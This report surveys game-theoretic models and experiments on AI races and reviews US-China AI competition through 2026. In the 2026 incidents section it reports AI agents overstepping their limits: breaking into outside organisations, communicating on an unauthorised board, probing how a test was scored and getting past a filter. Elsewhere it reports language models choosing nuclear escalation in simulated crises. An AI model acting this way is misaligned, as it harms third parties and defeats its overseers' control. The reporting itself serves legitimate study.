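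Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside AI companies could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased systems. But the extension assumes that an AI system can't cause a disaster before release. Secrecy would be more dangerous if an unreleased system could escape its developer's control.

In the earlier paper, too, both firms may race until disaster strikes if each takes too long to learn that the other has stopped, because neither can count on its rival to return its restraint in time. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that would prefer to stop at once if the other did too, but fear that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. With little trust, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop immediately or never. With a great deal of trust, two reasonable firms almost certainly stop.

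At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make each firm less willing to stop first. If each firm will learn fairly soon that the other has stopped, it is tempted to wait for that news. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is faster still.

### When the disaster cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to a much bleaker conclusion about two states racing to AGI. Suppose that deploying AGI costs 10 and has an even chance of going well. If it goes well, the state that deployed it gains 100 and the other gets nothing. If it goes badly, each state loses 200. The payoffs are then:

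- Going first: half of 100, minus half of 200, minus 10, which is −60.
- Letting the other state go first: minus half of 200, which is −100.

Going first has a terrible expected payoff, but waiting for the rival to go first has a worse one. Raising the loss from a disaster to 2,000 changes the payoffs to −960 for going first and −1,000 for waiting, so going first is still better by 40. The disaster hurts both states equally whoever deploys the AGI, so its size does not affect which choice is better.

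If the disaster causes a loss of 200, going first beats going second whenever the prize is worth more than 20, but is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is worth more than 220. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens the range, so with a loss of 2,000 it would run from 20 to 2,020. Tan therefore predicts that a smaller accident would not slow the race, however frightening it was. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident that convinced both firms that the risk was higher could make them pace.

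Distrust of a rival's competence makes Tan's race worse. Suppose each state believes its own AGI has a 60 per cent chance of going well, but its rival's only 50 per cent. Each then believes that going first would cut the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which gives it another reason to go first, worth a tenth of the harm a disaster would do. A state that fears disaster more therefore now has a stronger reason to hurry.

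Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that doesn't launch a first strike normally survives, so waiting is worth about zero, not −100. With the same numbers, a first strike with an even chance of disarming the enemy would have to be worth more than 220 to be rational, and a worse nuclear war would raise that figure. The attacker's formula is the same as the one for AGI, with only the value of waiting changed.

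The weakness of Tan's argument is that it leaves out the case where both states wait. Suppose that outcome is worth zero, and there is some chance the rival will hold back if you do. If a disaster is worth -200, waiting is better than going first when that chance is above 40 per cent. If a disaster is worth -2,000, the chance only needs to be above 4 per cent. The size of the disaster no longer cancels out, and a worse disaster makes waiting more attractive.

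Tan's defence is that the race is already under way, so a state should expect its rival to continue. He distinguishes this from a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to race and a severe enough risk can keep them from starting. But states can change course during a race, as both superpowers did when they signed the ABM Treaty. The disagreement is about how likely a rival is to respond to restraint. Nobody has measured this, and it could depend on whether each side can see what the other is doing.

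### When a moratorium is in a state's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which a mutual pause is one possible outcome. Two states each choose once whether to race to superintelligence or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a pausing state has no chance of causing one but is less likely to win. A safe win is worth 1, and both states lose C in a catastrophe. In a winner-takes-all race, losing without a catastrophe is worth 0.

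The outcome depends on C and on how far ahead the leader is. The model's formulas give the following results for a winner-takes-all race in which a lead counts for a lot:

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
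| 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

If the states are level, a mutual pause is possible once a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as victory is good (C = 1.6). But until C reaches 8.9, each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. If one state is well ahead, C has to be higher before the laggard agrees to pause, but then neither state needs to trust the other, because the leader would pause even if the laggard raced, and the laggard knows this and prefers to pause too.

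When C is between these extremes, a large lead can result in the leader pausing while the laggard races. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning, the laggard can raise its own chance from 12 to 38 per cent by racing alone. The chance of catastrophe is then about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race.

A smaller prize helps the racers hold back. If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of 0, a pause between level states would become possible at a C of 0.8 and certain at 5.9. A less predictable outcome also helps, as it did in the one-shot race with luck.

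When both states pause in this model, one of them still wins the prize, but without any danger. A real moratorium of the kind Roussel and colleagues have in mind might postpone the prize for decades or cancel it, which would make pausing less attractive, especially to a leader who expects to win. The model also has only one round, so neither state can punish the other for cheating.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, and cite expert statements, new government safety institutes and polls. In one poll, 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. This is weak evidence about C, because a person can support a ban without thinking a catastrophe would be several times as bad as a Chinese victory. The polls also don't measure how Chinese leaders see the risk. Two of the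 paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a ban, and the paper had not been peer reviewed.

### Where the models part ways

All of these models assume that a disaster would hurt both sides. In the hopeful ones, one side's restraint also makes a disaster less likely. In Tan's bleaker model it doesn't, because if one side doesn't deploy AGI, its rival soon will, with the same odds of disaster. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a state that wins after pausing causes no disaster, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, the risk disappears if the leader stays at the threshold.

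A penalty that fell only on the state that deployed an unsafe AGI would discourage recklessness even in Tan's model, because, unlike a loss both states share, it wouldn't cancel out. Tan suggests that developers put up money in advance and lose it if they deploy a system without independent safety certification. He concedes that no state could afford the full amount, which is twice the cost of global ruin. Two superpowers would also have to find someone they both trusted to hold the money.

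Whether racers hold back also depends on how much the winner gains. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, neither firm can get so far ahead that the other can't respond, so neither can win outright. Tan assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely, so the loser has no later chance to punish cheating. If superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, the last stage of the race looks more like Tan's model, however well the two sides cooperated earlier. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would protect the loser from conquest, the race looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's.

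Sharing the prize could eliminate the suicide region, but under Tan's formula the loser's share must be very large. In the example where a disaster means a loss of 200, the loser would need 48 per cent of the benefits. The winner could also break its promise to share.

### The laggard's gamble

A large lead should let the leading state take its time. Tan agrees that a state would go back to weighing the full harm a disaster would do if inspections proved that its rival was years behind. But he expects inspections to make the race more dangerous near its end, when they could show the state that is behind that it is about to lose and push it to deploy an unsafe system.

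*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines this temptation in a race between two states. Both learn more about a technology over time, and in each round they can wait or deploy a version of it. More powerful versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses, and −1 if either causes a disaster, where e is the states' enmity and is always less than 1. Each state would therefore rather lose than suffer a disaster, but it may still risk one.

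An invented example shows why. Suppose a laggard has a 90 per cent chance of losing if it waits, and enmity is 0.8, so waiting is worth −0.72. It could instead deploy an immature system now, with a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 25 per cent chance of disaster and a 45 per cent chance that nothing happens. That gamble is worth −0.25 plus 45 per cent of −0.72, or about −0.57, so the laggard takes it. If it had caught up and had an even chance of winning, waiting would be worth −0.40 and the gamble −0.43, so it would wait. It would also wait if it were still behind but enmity were only 0.2.

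The paper compares such a state to a runner who can win only by cutting a corner. Runners who are level have less need to cheat, and those who are hopelessly behind tend to give up. A trailing state is dangerous when it is close enough for the gamble to work and hostile enough to want to try it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experiment with human players, also links unsafe choices to being behind. A leading state that expects such a gamble may deploy sooner to prevent it, so both states may become less careful.

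Safer technology can make an eventual disaster more likely. In one of the paper's examples with fairly low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful systems when the risk per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Between about 17 and 20 per cent the laggard holds back, and above 20 per cent neither deploys its most powerful system while one is still behind. Cutting the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 per cent can therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because both states start taking a risk they had avoided.

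The leader might instead give the laggard a reason to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Some of these pacts need no outside enforcement, because both sides do better by keeping them. But when the rewards of being first are high, even this kind of pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two falls within certain ranges.

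## Experiments and games that simulate an AI race

Formal models of AI races give different results partly because they are based on different assumptions about what a racer does when its rival speeds up or pulls ahead. Researchers have begun to test these assumptions by putting people and language models into simulated races.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of strangers play rival companies under five rules:

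1. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
2. Each round also pays a few points. Two Safe players get 1 each and two Unsafe players get 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
3. The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knows which round will be the last.
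4. Whoever is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. Players who are level get 50 each.
5. A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The loser runs no such risk.

Here is how three rounds might go for two players, Ana and Ben:

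| Round | Ana | Ben | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1 step, 1 point | 1 step, 1 point |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.5 steps, 3.4 points | 2 steps, 1.6 points |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 4 steps, 5.4 points | 3.5 steps, 3.6 points |

If both then play Safe twice and the race ends, Ana wins by half a step. She chose Unsafe in two rounds out of five, so with a maximum risk of 60 per cent she has a 24 per cent chance of losing everything. Otherwise she keeps 107.4 points. Ben keeps 5.6 points, worth about 11 pence.

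The game tempts players to cut just one corner. These are the average points a player can expect from a nine-round race, which is the average length:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who always plays Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, two players who choose Unsafe do slightly better than two careful ones, so choosing Unsafe isn't a mistake. At 60 and 90 per cent, both would do better if both were careful, but they cannot make a binding agreement, and a lead of half a step wins the whole prize.

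### What people did

The researchers recruited players online, and 340 finished the experiment. The players' average age was about 28, and almost half were South African. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but they were wrong. They added the 10 per cent version later. They also expected players' appetite for risk to affect their choices, so they had each player pick one of six coin-flip bets before the race. Players who picked riskier bets were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

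The rival's last move mattered much more. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. A player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would have about a 70 per cent chance after an Unsafe one. Players could have been retaliating, imitating the rival or afraid of losing ground.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant, and not significant at all when the analysis left out what the player had done in the first round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in the lead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers looked for both effects only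 after their original predictions had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely. Still, the result for lagging players agrees with the theoretical prediction that a trailing racer will gamble.

The stakes were tiny, and the setback hurt only the player who had cut corners. The game is therefore more like a race between two drug companies, in which the one that rushes may have to withdraw its product, than a race in which loss of control could ruin both sides. The risk of a shared disaster might make players more careful, or less careful if they expected the rival to cause it anyway, as in Tan's model.

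### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the two-player game to seven language models, each playing against itself. They compared the first five rounds with the human results:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

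Some of the models were more extreme than the averages show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. Two of the Gemini models always chose Unsafe at 10 per cent. Pham and colleagues also sorted all the players' opening moves into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, but Claude Opus 5 showed only two.

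Claude Opus 5's policy makes good sense given the payoffs, and the human players look strangely indifferent to risk. In a theoretical model in which strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population, Unsafe choices fall from 99 per cent at the lowest risk to 2 per cent at the highest. Among the human players, they fell only from 64 to 56 per cent.

However, the game is much easier for a model when it plays a copy of itself than when it plays a different model. Two copies tend to make the same choices, so neither falls far behind and a careful player seldom meets a reckless one. If the United States and China relied on different AI systems for advice, those systems might do much worse against each other than against copies of themselves.

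The results also depend heavily on the prompt. In one test, the researchers added a description of the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A government that used a language model to plan its AI strategy could get nearly any answer it wanted by changing a sentence in the prompt.

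Some models may not be able to keep track of the race. Pham and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those that asked it to update the state of the race after a move. The seven models may be better at this, but sensible-looking moves don't prove that they are.

### Races with more companies

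Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using two of the models:

| Companies | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% Unsafe | 84% Unsafe |
| 4 | 27% Unsafe | 87% Unsafe |
| 5 | 22% Unsafe | 84% Unsafe |

Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of rivals grew. GPT-5.4-nano chose it far less often with one rival (54 per cent of the time) than with two, but the third company may not explain the gap, because the two-player races weren't a matched comparison and the payoffs change with the number of companies. The companies share a fixed 4 points each round, and every Safe company loses 1 point, so two Safe companies gain 1 point each per round while five lose 0.2 each. A five-way tie for first place is worth 20 points to each company, compared with 50 for a two-way tie. Each figure in the table comes from just 30 races, too few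 to settle whether a fourth or fifth company adds danger, and formal models give conflicting answers to that question.

Position in the race seemed to affect GPT-5-nano, while GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same wherever it stood. Without any description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 per cent when it was last. With the boldest descriptions, it chose Unsafe more often when it was leading than when it was behind. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because companies had moved into the lead by often choosing Unsafe.

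### Role-playing Washington and Beijing

A role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising includes governments, spies and armies, which none of these experiments does. Four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies, over several turns that represent years. In each turn, a team divides its research effort among AI projects and takes up to two other actions, such as passing a law, poaching scientists or hacking a rival. It can keep these actions secret. The teams move at the same time, and a facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

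*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, which took nearly 200 hours to play. Three facilitators each listed what they had seen happen repeatedly, then sorted their lists together with a colleague who had run none of the games.

In these games, companies usually raced each other, telling governments that they put safety first while often neglecting it in private. The players tended to split into an American and a Chinese bloc. When one bloc was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. Some teams tried to negotiate near the end, but they usually ran out of time, and those that reached an agreement often broke it. The best results came from games in which the players saw the danger early, built trust and agreed on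 strict verification.

Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same turn. The facilitator then rolled separately for the safety of each system, and a single unsafe one ruled out a good ending for everybody. If each system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending would be 80 per cent with one winner, 64 per cent with two and 51 per cent with three. This is an argument for having fewer developers, but it comes from a rule of the game, not from anything the players did.

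The same is true of some of the other lessons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments intervened early. They also ran the games themselves and had written records of only 17 of the 43. Most players already knew something about AI, and some took part because they worried about it. The military attacks are more interesting because no rule required them. Players often chose to fight rather than accept defeat, but they had nothing real to lose. Actual leaders would be risking their own cities, so they would probably fight less readily.

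After watching these games, the facilitators became more worried about war over AI. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that guaranteed the independence of Western states. So they came to think it mattered a great deal, perhaps more than which side won, that the loser could trust the winner to leave it alone. Fearon expects a much stronger state to have trouble making such a guarantee believable.

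### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only about a quarter of the time, and in 329 turns no model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice the game's accident rule turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Claude never chose it. Deadlines made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive. It used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. If an AI race has a visible finish line, this is a reason not to let such a model advise the losing side. Some of the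 crises set a rising power against a declining one, and both sides argued for acting before their chance passed, much as Fearon's theory would predict. But the rising power's instructions included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, so the models may have been following their instructions.

### Nobody races alone

None of these studies includes a developer with no rival, so they can't show how much of the recklessness comes from competition.

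The rules that Pham and colleagues used for larger races suggest that a lone company would have no good reason to cut corners at any of the three risk levels. With nobody to share the 4 points, it would earn 3 points a round by playing Safe and 4 by playing Unsafe, and it would win the prize either way. Over nine rounds, always playing Safe would be worth 127 points, while always playing Unsafe would be worth 122 even at the lowest risk.

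Real people playing alone might still choose Unsafe because they were bored, misread the rules or wanted the extra point. In the human experiment, players chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time across the three risk levels. If lone players chose it 40 per cent of the time, rivalry would explain only 18 of those 58 percentage points. If lone players almost never chose it, rivalry would explain nearly all 58.

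## The competition between the United States and China in 2025 and 2026

Whether the present competition is bipolar depends on how far China is behind the United States, and the published figures disagree.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. But Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, the lead had changed hands several times since early 2025, and Anthropic's best model was 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026.

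Small percentage gaps can be misleading near the top of a scale. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that in October analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent on a test called LiveBench, where a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. But if the maximum is 100, DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost about 14 per cent more.

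The choice of test matters even more. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested an earlier DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about two months behind the frontier. CAISI used some tests whose questions aren't public and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

| Test | GPT-5.5 (American) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
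|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions, public | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing real software faults, public | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles, mostly not public | 79% | 46% |

CAISI belongs to the US government, one of the two rivals, but it chose its tests before it saw the results. It also found a Chinese model ahead of its own earlier estimate. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that this model, released in June, was about as capable as an American model from the previous December, a lag of six months.

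Even a lag in months depends on how you calculate it. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 120 in May, and a Chinese model scores 115 in September. China is eight months behind if you count from the January model and four if you count from the May model. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to draw a smooth line through the scores, which would give five months here.

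Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November, the best American model scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that the gap could grow to nine months, though it notes that a recent change in the index's method hurt Chinese models. These comparisons leave out unreleased models.

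China is much further behind in money and chips. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, more than twenty times the disclosed Chinese figure, which probably leaves out a lot of state funding. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's newest AI chip can do about 25 times as many operations per second as Huawei's next one when running a model. This comparison doesn't account for how many chips each country has. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips but can't make up for the chips it lacks.

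More computing power doesn't always produce a much better model. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, an American model released in July 2025, took about 120 times as much computation to train as Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model released four months later. Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch's index and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145, a difference well within the margin of error. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, Grok 4 took about 12 times as much computation to train.

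One possible reason is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Moonshot. Moonshot has attributed Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's design. If distillation explains much of China's progress, China can stay close behind the United States but will find it hard to overtake, because once it caught up it would have no better model to copy. China would also gain less from an American pause than many Americans fear.

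A country six to nine months behind is a close follower, and could perhaps take the lead if the leader stumbled. The United States is therefore ahead but isn't the only AI superpower. A seven-month lead would matter far more during an intelligence explosion.

Counting only two racers is also misleading. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading companies in the United States and dozens of contenders in China. In the November ranking, OpenAI, Google and Meta all ranked between Anthropic and the best Chinese model. The closest competitor behind an American company is therefore usually another American company. Chinese developers also face a crowded home market, with more than 1,100 language models and a price war.

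### Is it a race?

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that the two countries are pursuing different goals. Chinese policy provides good evidence for this. China's main plan for AI doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The plan is mostly about spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious attempt at AGI would probably require.

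However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. The Chinese government could also change its mind, so American officials who plan for a Chinese AGI project may be right in 2028 even if they are wrong today.

*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews 62 academic publications that use the phrase "AI cold war" and traces the phrase to a 2018 magazine article. Some of these works accept the phrase because AI has military uses and both countries' armed forces are investing in it. Critics object that the phrase exaggerates Chinese capabilities, much as American officials once exaggerated Soviet bombers and missiles. They also argue that it helps technology firms and defence contractors, encourages militarisation and makes cooperation harder.

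The first objection has held up less well than the others. One work that He and Heeks cite counted 61 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones. For 2025, Stanford counted 50 and 30.

The commercial motive is easier to document. Transformer reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a campaign paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. Some people who make such arguments surely believe them, but they would have a commercial reason to make them even if they didn't.

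Many American leaders now talk about AI as a winner-take-all contest. In September 2026, Donald Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* also quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that if there were going to be killer robots, he preferred American ones.

A race can start even if only one side believes in it at first. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, describes a technological security dilemma in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese progress then convinces Washington that it needs to add restrictions and move faster. The magazine has an interest in arguing against restrictions, but it describes the standard mechanism of a security dilemma, which doesn't require either side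 to want a race.

### Anthropic's condition for pausing

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is unusually direct evidence that competition can weaken a commitment to safety, because the company wrote the condition down. It is weaker evidence about competition between countries. Chinese models are several months behind and other American companies are much closer, so the competitor that stops Anthropic from pausing would probably be American. In that case, a larger American lead over China would not affect whether Anthropic paused.

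### The break-ins and the pauses of 2026

That summer both Anthropic and OpenAI did stop some of their work, after their AI agents had got into other organisations' computers. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task by itself, using software tools.)

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that investigated, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Such attempts to get a better score are behind the worry about loss of control.

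At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly. The earliest test was in April.

OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

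The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

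The incidents best explain when the companies paused, since each pause followed an incident. The pauses also show that competition doesn't make pausing impossible. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, only about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead over China, so OpenAI lost little ground to China. It could have lost more to Anthropic, but Anthropic was also holding back some of its work that summer. We don't know whether either company would have paused for as long if the other had been racing ahead.

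It is less clear whether competition caused the break-ins. A company in a hurry may check its test equipment less carefully, but nobody has shown that this happened here. A company without rivals could also forget to disconnect a test from the internet. Sagan's history of nuclear accidents suggests that large organisations make such mistakes even without a race.

### Arguments about slowing down

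In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for the industry to pace its progress. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian states allowed, so he also wanted that lead to be as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

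She thinks the obstacle is largely psychological. When American models are ahead on tests, people worry instead about China's electricity, data or engineers. She considers most of these worries exaggerated. For example, of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. If she is right, a larger lead won't produce a slowdown by itself, because people will find another Chinese advantage to worry about.

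Democrats in Congress wanted to delay a recess to pass AI safeguards. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, answered that rushed regulation would mean the United States "will lose the race to China". NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that after Kimi K3 came out, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, similarly argued that the country shouldn't let excessive regulation slow it down.

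China's government has also rejected calls to slow down. Leia Wang, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the government sees these calls as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. After Amodei's essay, the Foreign Ministry complained that "narratives of threat" were disrupting the global governance of AI. China's suspicion is reasonable, since Amodei openly wanted the United States and its partners to keep their lead while they slowed down. It resembles the Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan.

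Officials in both countries cite foreign rivalry as the reason for refusing to slow AI development, but it may not be the only one. American companies opposed safety rules that would have cost them money, and China needs economic growth whether or not the United States is ahead. We can't tell how many of these officials would support a slowdown if they had no foreign rival.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

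It may still ease the rivalry among American companies a little, because each is less likely to fall behind by hiring auditors if the others hire them too. But it does nothing to slow AI development, and no Chinese company signed it. The break-ins had made it awkward for the companies to promise nothing. It is unclear whether fear of China or pressure from the companies kept the promises weak, since both worked against stronger ones.

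### Safety in China

Chinese rules are binding, but they mostly address other dangers. Since 2023, companies whose chatbots could influence public opinion have had to assess the chatbots' security and register their algorithms with the authorities. New rules for chatbots that imitate people took effect in July 2026. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could threaten China's political and ideological security and make hacking easier. Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026) notes that top Chinese leaders have also called for faster development.

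China also has researchers who work on catastrophic risks. CBS News mentions the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and quotes Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, who believes the danger of human extinction is growing daily. Xi warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026. These examples don't show how much Chinese companies spend on safety.

CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused when asked to build working attacks on software step by step. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, helped with attacks on computer systems without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment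 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it well below the best models at such tasks, which made its willingness to help less dangerous.

Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model, and its developer can't withdraw copies that have already been downloaded. A company that expects users to remove the safeguards has less reason to spend money on them.

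Chinese companies may be neglecting safeguards to keep up with the United States, but there are at least two other possible explanations. Free or cheap open models help them win customers in a very competitive home market, and their regulators may care more about political content than about biology. American models have stronger safeguards even though their developers are racing too, so racing alone can't explain the difference. A developer in the lead may find it easier to maintain safeguards, as some of the formal models predict, but the two industries also differ in many other ways.

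### Trying to widen the lead

The United States is acting to keep its lead. In October 2022 it restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, but Chinese companies could still rent American chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires many of those data centres to get a licence before selling large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some existing suppliers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

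Some evidence suggests that such controls work. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. Its next flagship might not appear until the middle of 2027. Both claims come from a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, which Singapore's The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A Chinese company might exaggerate the damage to win government help, or play it down to reassure investors.

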